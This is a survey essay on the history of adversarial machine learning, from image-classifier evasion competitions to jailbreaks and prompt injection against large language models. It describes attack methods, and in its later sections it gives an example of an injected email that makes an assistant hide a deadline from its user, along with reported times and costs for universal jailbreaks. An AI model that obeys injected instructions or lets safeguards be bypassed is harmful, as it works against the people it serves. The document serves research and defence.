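The winning defence labelled 95.3 per cent of images correctly on average across 145 attacks, but only 11.8 per cent against one of them. The average barely reflects such a failure, because a single attack can lower it by at most 0.7 of a percentage point. It also includes the targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker. A real attacker would use the strongest attack available, so the worst case is the more useful figure. The entry with the best worst-case score ranked only 24th.

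Even the worst case gave the defenders an advantage, because none of the attackers knew which defence they were facing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the second-place defence, random resizing and padding, a few months later.

### How the winning entries worked

The Tsinghua team's attack repeats small gradient steps but remembers the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

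Here g is a running total of gradients, α is the step size and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. If one pixel's gradients in three successive steps are in the proportions 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 after this division, an attack without the running total moves the pixel up, then down, then up. With μ = 1, which the team used in the untargeted track, the totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the pixel moves up every time.

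The team reasoned that ordinary repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, and that a steadier direction would transfer better to other networks. They also attacked a weighted average of the raw scores of eight networks, because an image that fools all eight is more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen.

Their defence was a second network that estimated the perturbation and subtracted it before classification. They trained it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures that they had altered with a range of attacks. The training goal was to restore the classifier's response in one of its last layers rather than the original pixels, because small errors left in the pixels might still have misled the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues point out that this family of defences worked well against attackers who did not know about it, but fails against an attacker who does.

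The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018, which drew more than 60 teams, gave attackers more information. They could query a model repeatedly and see its decisions, and the organisers kept testing new attacks against the five best current models, and new models against the best attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, reports that most winning models were trained on adversarial examples made with several networks, and that denoisers were "notably absent". It bases this on correspondence with other entrants, and nobody ran the 2017 winner under the new rules. Still, the absence of denoisers fits the view that they had done well in 2017 because the attackers knew so little.

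### Workshops and a conference

Security researchers had held workshops on attacks against learning systems since 2007. After 2016, the larger security, machine learning and computer vision conferences added their own. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy added a workshop on deep learning and security in 2018, CVPR held one on adversarial machine learning in 2020, and ICML held workshops on the same subject in 2022 and 2023.

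In July 2022, Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini, Pavel Laskov and Konrad Rieck ran a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl to bring together researchers from machine learning and information security, ten years after the first meeting there on machine learning and security. *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, lists its themes as attacks, defences, theoretical foundations and the explanation of models' decisions.

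Several participants criticised their own field. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor said the pressure to publish had led researchers to put the number of papers above their quality. They also said, six years after CleverHans was released, that researchers still lacked automatic tools to detect when an attack used in a test had failed.

Giovanni Apruzzese complained that peer reviewers accept familiar benchmark datasets with hardly any description but distrust unfamiliar ones. Leading security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers said it lacked details about the data, which he had put in an appendix. This is one disappointed author's account, but if it is typical, researchers have an incentive to keep testing on the same few datasets.

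A working group at the seminar found too many papers on effective attacks in vision and too few in areas such as finance. It suggested that researchers gain little from studying real systems. Getting permission can take months, and once the owner has fixed the flaw, nobody can compare a new attack with the old one. The group named four papers on real systems that each had fewer than 60 citations, though it gave no comparable figure for papers on benchmarks.

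The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023, in Raleigh, North Carolina. It covers attacks and defences along with privacy and fairness, so authors no longer have to present such work as either a machine learning contribution or a security one. Its fourth edition was in Munich in March 2026. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) already groups SaTML with USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy as a top-tier venue.

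### Public programmes and catalogues

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. "Deception" here covers poisoning as well as evasion. The programme's goals were a theory of what makes a model vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and realistic ways to test them. DARPA helped fund further work on ART, and the programme's contractors built Armory, a public test system that runs attacks from ART. Google contributed a self-study course on testing defences.

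In 2020 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, published the first version of its ATLAS catalogue with Microsoft and other companies. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of computer intruders' methods. ATLAS lists what an attacker may do at each stage of an operation, where fooling a model is usually one step towards something else the attacker wants. It describes evasion as preparing data that keeps a model from correctly identifying what the data contains, for example to get malware past a detector. It has a separate entry for making the adversarial data.

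The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its own taxonomy with a draft in October 2019, which it presented as a step towards securing applications of artificial intelligence against manipulation (NIST, 2019). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, NIST published its guidance in January 2024 and an updated edition on 24 March 2025. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), aims to provide "a common language" for the field. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says its terminology is for both the machine learning and the cybersecurity communities.

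The taxonomy defines an evasion attack as one in which the adversary generates adversarial examples for a deployed model. The definition combines a security term, "evasion attack", with a machine learning term, "adversarial examples". Unlike ATLAS, the taxonomy organises attacks around the model, according to the stage of its life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

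### One thing with several names

In a 2018 reading list for newcomers, Carlini already treated "evasion attacks" and "adversarial examples" as names for the same subfield. The list began with the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, which many machine learning researchers had overlooked.

Other terms remained confusing. Biggio and Roli's abstract uses "adversarial examples" for inputs altered at either training or test time, while most machine learning papers use the term only for inputs altered at test time. They also note that some recent work called poisoned data "adversarial training examples". That name is easy to confuse with adversarial training, which is a defence.

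Even a single attack can have several names. The attack that repeats fast gradient sign steps is called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM. When it starts from a random point within the budget, most researchers call it projected gradient descent (PGD). Kurakin and colleagues object to this name because projected gradient descent is a general optimisation method and the other versions project their steps in the same way. The name is still common, and anyone comparing two papers has to check whether "PGD" and "BIM" differ in anything besides the starting point.

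Machine learning and security researchers misunderstand each other more deeply over the word "robustness". In machine learning, it usually means that a model's answer stays correct throughout a stated set of inputs, whereas security researchers want to know whether an opponent can achieve a goal. A malware detector might be robust in the first sense because it gives the right answer after any change to five features, yet an attacker who can add fifty features might still evade it.

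### Counting the papers

The number of papers grew much faster than the field's shared vocabulary. No single count of these papers covers the whole period, and the available counts measure different things.

| Count | Period | Papers | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | About 2016 to 2017 | More than 150 | Not stated |
| Carlini's list | To November 2019 | More than 1,000 | Papers on adversarial examples, unfiltered |
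| Carlini's list | To September 2025 | 13,697 | The same list, at its last update |
| Waseda University's continuation | 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | A classifier trained on Carlini's list |

All four figures count papers on arXiv. The first may leave out papers that only describe attacks, because Biggio and Roli give it in a footnote to a sentence about countermeasures.

Carlini's list grew by roughly 180 papers a month between November 2019 and September 2025, and the Waseda list by about 244 a month. The higher rate may not mean that publication accelerated, because the two lists select papers differently. Waseda University uses a simple text classifier that weighs the words in each paper, as early spam filters did with emails, and includes every paper that scores at least 40 per cent.

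The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998 on papers left out of its training, which means that it scored a randomly chosen relevant paper above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8 per cent of the time. Even with this score, a large share of the papers it lists could be irrelevant, because irrelevant papers are so much more common. For example, if 200 of the 20,000 papers published in a month were about adversarial examples, and the classifier found all 200 but wrongly accepted 0.5 per cent of the rest, it would add 99 irrelevant papers, about a third of the resulting list.

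The 226 entries for August 2026 include papers on other subjects. One tests detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and another uses machine learning to protect websites against attacks on their databases. Many more deal with poisoning, or with instructions that make language models misbehave. The classifier was trained on Carlini's list, so some of this breadth may come from the list. The figures show no sign that research has slowed, but they don't measure how much of the recent growth concerns test-time attacks.

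Other people keep lists of papers by hand. Lorenz's *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)* includes papers that focus on adversarial examples or use them extensively, though he warns that he has probably missed some.

### Who cites whom

Counting citations could in principle test Biggio and Roli's complaint that deep learning researchers ignored earlier security work. Two large studies of the literature come close to doing this. In *A survey on adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2022), Long, Gao and colleagues mapped the citations among 5,923 articles from Scopus, a database of academic publications. In *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (2024), Paracha and Arshad analysed publications from 2000 to 2023. They found that China and the United States had produced the most publications, and that Biggio had 143 co-authors, which they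 take as a sign that ideas were spreading.

Neither study's published summary gives figures for how often one community cites another. Paracha and Arshad also report that more than 90 per cent of recent publications were in journals. Most of the field's best-known papers appeared at conferences, so the pair's sample probably misrepresents the field.

Zhang's data partly answer this question. They come from the bibliographies of 16 papers that survey areas of AI security and privacy, all from security conferences or SaTML. After removing duplicates and anything that was neither an attack nor a defence, Zhang had 1,162 papers, of which 629 had appeared at AI conferences and journals and 279 at security ones. These surveys therefore draw heavily on machine learning research, although AI venues also publish far more papers to choose from. There is no matching count for surveys at machine learning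 conferences, so the data cannot show whether those surveys also draw on security research. The data cover privacy and model theft as well as evasion.

Zhang was mainly interested in what each community publishes. The table gives the ratio of attack papers to defence papers among those the surveys cite.

| Community | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 3.00, NDSS 2.33, CCS 1.95 |
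| Machine learning | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences. One new failure is enough for an attack paper, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without reducing accuracy. That alone doesn't explain why machine learning conferences in this sample, unlike security ones, lean slightly towards defences. Security reviewers may be quicker to doubt a defence, or machine learning researchers may find a new training method more interesting than another attack.

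The choice of surveys also affects the ratios. One of the 16 is about black-box attacks and cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Much of the work on black-box attacks uses images, so this survey alone may account for a good part of the imbalance in vision. Three of the surveys that cite mostly defences are about particular kinds of protection. A higher share of defences also does not necessarily mean better protection. Later attacks defeated many defences from leading machine learning conferences, and Zhang recorded each paper's type, year and venue but not whether its defence held up.

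A second, smaller sample shows a similar pattern. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, selected 54 works, of which 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and only 7 from the four main security conferences.

None of the three communities has an obvious venue for research on less popular kinds of data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that work with tables, such as records of network traffic. It found 53 papers spread over 46 venues, so anyone who followed only the leading conferences would have missed most of them.

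## The dispute over realistic attackers, 2018 to 2026

Most researchers who tested defences on images assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen picture and may change each pixel only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who this attacker might be. They counted well over fifty recent papers that made this assumption, many of which claimed to improve security, but could not find a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable. Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had done much to popularise the assumption, was one of the five authors.

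They sorted attackers into five classes by what they may submit to the model.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given input that a person cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Any version of a given input that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past a face recognition camera and security guards |
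| Any input with a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to stop a copyright filter from recognising it. The viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border, so the streamer doesn't need to hide the changes from them. Pirates were already making such visible changes by cropping films or filming a television screen. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, for instance to go unnoticed for longer, but can make a larger one if that fails.

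Gilmer and colleagues also thought that many attackers would not bother with machine learning. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and in any light. Designers of automated cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. A driver who fools a speed camera's plate reader with a computed pattern may only cause a person to review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs defeats the reviewer as well.

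### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

The simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues considered is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. They concluded that, without good information about the attacker, one should assume that a less accurate model is also less secure.

The paper includes Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error for nearly every image on most undefended networks, although these errors are a tiny fraction of all possible images. He wanted designers to estimate how often their model would face an attack. In one comparison he had co-written, a defence was worth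 using only if attacks of the assumed kind made up at least 7.1 per cent of inputs.

The 2020 CIFAR-10 ranking allows a similar calculation. The ordinary network labelled 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly and none under attack, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.14 and 44.04 per cent. If a share p of the inputs are attacks, the two networks do equally well when

94.78(1 − p) = 87.14(1 − p) + 44.04p

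which gives a p of about 0.15. Someone who minds all errors equally should therefore choose the defended network only if more than about 15 per cent of inputs are attacks. A company that loses far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary mistake would choose it at a much lower share.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which other researchers had failed to break within its budget of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the network got every image wrong. They then drew a line at a random angle across each digit, without using any knowledge of the network. Half the time, they found an error within six attempts.

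### What companies reported

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) of Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and ordinary malware. When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none made products like cars or drones.

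These answers are weak evidence about the risk, since only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The answers on the most harmful attack add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could give only one answer. The number of organisations that lacked the right tools to protect their models is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the results section.

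For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer, Battista Biggio and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had seen. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their systems. Only five of these described an attack on machine learning, while most of the others described data breaches, ordinary computer crime or something too vague to classify. Three of the five described evasion. One reported job seekers who used spam to do better in an automated search. The other two reported recognition errors in automated vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

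The 139 people reported only one clear case, which suggests that deliberate evasion was rare or that practitioners rarely noticed it, since a successful evasion raises no alarm. Answering another question, one participant described users who submitted different comments to learn what would trigger the abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. These users were carrying out a black-box attack by hand, although the participant did not list it as a circumvention.

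For a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned 271 practitioners to find out whether the conditions for an attack existed. A white-box evasion attack requires the attacker to inspect the model and submit inputs, and outsiders could do both in 4.1 per cent of cases. In another 34.6 per cent, they could submit inputs but not inspect the model. The team also compared the number of queries these systems allowed with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

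| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly study numbers of queries that are uncommon in practice, where companies tend to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. But the mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, about 24 per cent of the sample. The clearer lesson is that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries would work on many more systems. An attacker could also avoid queries by transferring examples from a surrogate model, and the team called for more research on transfer when the attacker knows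 neither the model nor its data.

### The price of a rejected query

Counting queries treats them all as equally costly. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this is wrong for systems that look for harmful content. If someone uploads pictures to a social network to test its filter, an accepted picture costs almost nothing, but a rejected one may get the account suspended. They propose measuring

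cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries and c₀ is the small cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter rejects, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each rejection.

An attacker who sees only the filter's decisions can choose a direction in which to change the image and measure how far the image must move before the filter accepts it. Most attacks measure this distance by repeatedly halving an interval, as Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters did, so the filter rejects many of the test images. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five published attacks on an ImageNet network and counted a query as rejected whenever the network gave the original label, which happened for between 50 and 84 per cent of queries. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, typically took 328 to get within a budget of 8/255, and 244 of those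 were rejected.

They redesigned the attacks to make fewer rejected queries, even if that meant making more accepted ones. The idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it, while breaking as few eggs as possible. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions along a line. Repeatedly halving the interval takes ten queries, and the filter might reject five of them. An attacker who starts well inside the accepted region and moves toward the boundary one position at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is rejected.

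The better method depends on how heavily a rejection counts relative to a query. If a rejection counts as much as 1,000 queries, halving takes the equivalent of 5,010 queries and the slow approach at most 2,000. If it counts as much as only ten, halving takes the equivalent of 60 queries and the slow approach up to 1,010.

The redesigned attacks reduced the number of rejected queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned RayS reduced rejections by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made two to three times as many accepted queries. The researchers also used it to evade a commercial detector of sexual images, with 2.2 times fewer rejections than the original RayS. The tradeoff was much worse for another attack, HopSkipJump, which needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries to cut rejections by less than half.

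Even the improved version of RayS would need roughly 100 rejected queries per image on ImageNet. If a site suspended accounts after a few rejections, an attacker could buy more accounts, but this would be expensive. An attack that looks efficient in a paper may therefore be impractical against a filter that keeps records of its users.

### What real attackers did

The best-known challenge to the field came shortly after the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, when a group of researchers and practitioners presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) at the first SaTML conference. They reviewed recent papers from leading conferences and described three case studies, with help from large companies. One case study covered 100 phishing pages (pages that imitate a company's website to steal passwords) that had evaded a detector in use. According to *Evasion Adversarial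 Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to make a real adversarial attack.

Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* describes a talk that two members of the group, Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, gave that year on eleven tactics phishers use to evade detectors. Some evasions are easy. For example, if a detector identifies the imitated company by its logo, a phisher can leave the logo out. But the page also has to convince the person who reads it, so phishing is one of the few cases in which human perception limits the attacker. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues studied how users perceive phishing pages designed to evade detectors. They cite both academic experiments and analyses of real pages as evidence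 that phishing detectors are easy to evade.

A hundred pages that got past one detector cannot show that no criminal uses gradients, and an investigator who sees only the finished page usually has to guess how the attacker made it. The claim was still being made in 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* applied it to network intrusion detectors. Attackers normally cannot inspect or query these detectors, and dependencies among the inputs limit what an attacker can change. The paper argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for these systems.

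How much malicious use there has been depends on how one defines an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues define it as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. By that definition, criminals have produced adversarial examples for decades, in misspelled spam, advertisements hidden in noisy pictures, pirated streams and phishing pages. If the term covers only small perturbations computed from a model or a surrogate, the known attacks on commercial systems described here were all demonstrations by researchers. These include the early attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google, the test of the commercial image filter, and a recent attack on a malware detection system in production.

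Writers do not always distinguish researchers' demonstrations from crimes. Kumar and colleagues say that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced "some degree of adversarial attacks", but not how many of these were researchers' tests. The distinction matters to a company deciding what to defend against first, because a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not that a criminal would find it worth the effort.

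### The case for artificial attackers

Supporters of the standard tests, like Carlini and colleagues in 2019, treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, because a model that withstands every change that keeps a picture's content must also withstand the small ones. They do not usually claim that criminals work within a budget of 8/255. But the digit network that failed when only the background changed had already shown that passing the test does not guarantee much.

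A fixed budget also makes the problem measurable. Small changes leave the correct label in place, so researchers can test thousands of altered pictures without having anyone check the labels. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had intended this as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, this had not happened. The best defences involved training models directly on the measure used to test them, and did not seem to protect against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing models on types of alteration left out of training, although they did not expect this to stop an intelligent attacker.

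*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the point about gradients by suggesting that a real attacker could try random changes and keep the best, where the researchers used the gradient to choose which changes to try. On this view, the gradient is a shortcut to weaknesses that an attacker could find without it. This is plausible, but an attacker without the gradient would probably need more attempts, perhaps many more. In the researchers' own tests, the gradient was good at picking out the bytes that mattered, and trying more candidates beyond a certain number helped little. Each failed attempt on a live system could also raise an alarm.

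Testing against a stronger attacker than any seen so far also protects a system when its circumstances change. A company can raise its query limit or publish its model at any time, and Grosse and colleagues warned against security assessments that rely on such settings. Their survey covered only the access that practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be larger. But a designer who prepares for an attacker with complete knowledge may neglect simple attacks that are much more likely. Gilmer and colleagues recommended addressing random alterations and difficult ordinary inputs first, since a model that fails on those will also fail against an expert attacker who can make the same changes.

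The two sides disagree least about research that does not assume an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempted such work, including Szegedy and colleagues' original study, from their criticism. They thought many papers on small perturbations would be better presented as contributions to machine learning, because an error is worth removing even if only an optimisation program would find it. Goodfellow added that such basic research might later be useful for security too.

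## The shift to large language models, 2023 to 2026

A large language model continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Researchers use the term alignment for the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. Unlike an image classifier or a spam filter, a large language model can do many tasks, such as writing, translating and programming. As an agent, it can also read a user's email, run code and operate a browser. From 2023, many researchers who had attacked classifiers moved on to these models, joined by many people who had never worked on classifiers.

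### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text a model reads, so that the model works for the attacker instead of the person or company it should serve. The injection is indirect if the instructions are in an email, web page or document that the model reads while doing another task.

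In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user doesn't learn about the deadline or the attack.

The robots that obeyed misleading signs had in effect received an indirect prompt injection. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both test-time attacks, but the attacker does not have to start from an ordinary input or stay close to one, which makes these attacks more like spam than like altered photographs.

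### A judgement instead of a label

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares research on language models with the earlier work, which was mostly on images.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A label other than the known correct one | A reply that someone judges harmful, or an action the user did not want |
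| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, within a budget such as 8/255 | Any of the text the attacker controls |
| How an attack searches | Along the gradient, in small steps | Among separate words, with nothing in between |
| What researchers can inspect | Usually the whole model | Often only a company's service, which may change without notice |

They define the worst case for a model f and input x as

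δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier, d is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible reply y₁, …, y_T, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

No formula separates harmful replies from harmless ones. People disagree about what is harmful, and a model may agree to a dangerous request but then give a useless answer. Developers also train their models to refuse different things. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer has trained its model to avoid this.

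Most researchers now have a second language model judge whether a model's replies are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Even a good judge can inflate a low failure rate. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 attacks. A judge that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 980 replies will count about 49 failures, more than twice the true number.

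Searching for an attack is also harder in text than in images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. An attacker can use a gradient to help choose which token to replace, but cannot change a token slightly, as they can a pixel. In early 2025, automated attacks still did worse than human attackers, and typically succeeded well under 100 per cent of the time even against undefended models.

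One of the best checks on a defence's evaluation is that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. This check does not work for language models, because automated attacks on them fail even with an almost unlimited budget, so researchers can learn little about either the model or the attack from a failure. Human attackers' advantage over automated attacks may be temporary, however. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

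Closed services are also difficult to evaluate because outsiders often cannot see which defenses or settings are in use. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks computed on open models also worked on companies' closed ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter for the published examples. Cisco, which sells security products, later tested 15 closed models with conversations of several turns. Turning on one model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, lowered the attack success rate by about 45 percentage points. People using a product built on that model might not know whether this mode is on.

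### Is the field making progress?

In February 2025, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr first posted a position paper in which they argued that research on attacks and defences had become worse off with language models, because its problems were less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They presented it at an IEEE security workshop that year, and ICML listed it in 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the abstract, they warn more cautiously that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

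Prompt injection is a good test of the argument because its success is often easy to define, for example by whether the agent sent an email. Yet these attacks are still hard to evaluate. A realistic test needs an environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers simulate one. The attacker may also use any text the agent reads, and the developer may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

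The paper also lists four objections to its own position. One is that researchers have finally begun to study real security problems, which are messier than small changes to pixels, and that they do so by choice and could still study simple ones. This is a fair point, but it explains the lack of measurable progress rather than disputing it.

Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to label every cat, and nothing else, as a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that someone can get dangerous knowledge through a series of harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define which outputs the model should never produce.

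Some companies and researchers think that several layers of protection can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They answer the objection that newer models are visibly harder to attack by saying that average behaviour has improved much more than worst-case behaviour. They want each paper to state whether it is about a real security problem or about scientific understanding. A fuzzy definition of harm may be acceptable in security work, but they think scientific work needs narrow problems with exact rules.

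Schwinn and colleagues had independently reached a similar diagnosis, and they wrote more about remedies. They propose testing attacks on simple goals that a program can check without a judge, such as making a model use slurs. A developer could also train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives one particular input. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so a failed search shows a weakness in the search. This would restore something like the old check with an unlimited budget. They also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and research access to closed models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

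The strongest counterargument they raise is that real systems include filters and monitor their users, and progress on a simplified task may create a false sense of security. Research on small perturbations had the same problem. Researchers could use a secret-key test to find the best search method, but not to determine whether a product is safe.

They also point out that a second program can read a language model's reply and block it. Defenders of image classifiers lacked this advantage because a classifier returns only a label, which contains no sign of an attack. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 had to find traces of tiny changes in the input, so their failure is weak evidence against filters that look for harmful meaning.

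### Harder to defeat, but still defeated

Filters of this kind have helped. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts at UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of malicious requests, and found one for every system they tested. Finding and applying a publicly known weakness in one leading model took an expert 10 minutes, but jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack.

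This comparison covers only requests about biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off separate filters and cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse.

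More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them.

Jailbreaks still defeated cyber safeguards in 2026. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

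FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, seems to contradict this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In July it tested four models with the same automated attacks and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and put the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 across all domains and $24 for cyber attacks alone.

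The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, whereas the institute's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI says it had countered the specific attacks reported to it before release. FAR.AI says its test sets a floor and does not certify that a model is safe. It adds that a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Its figures do show how uneven protection was across models, which matters because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

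It is also unclear how serious a jailbreak must be to count as a failure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on a Claude model after someone found a narrow jailbreak, according to the technology company F5. Anthropic complied but objected that every deployed model has such weaknesses. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and the model returned with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests, though it also stopped some legitimate programming requests. Because those tests used a known attack, they provide little evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who knows about it and tries something else.

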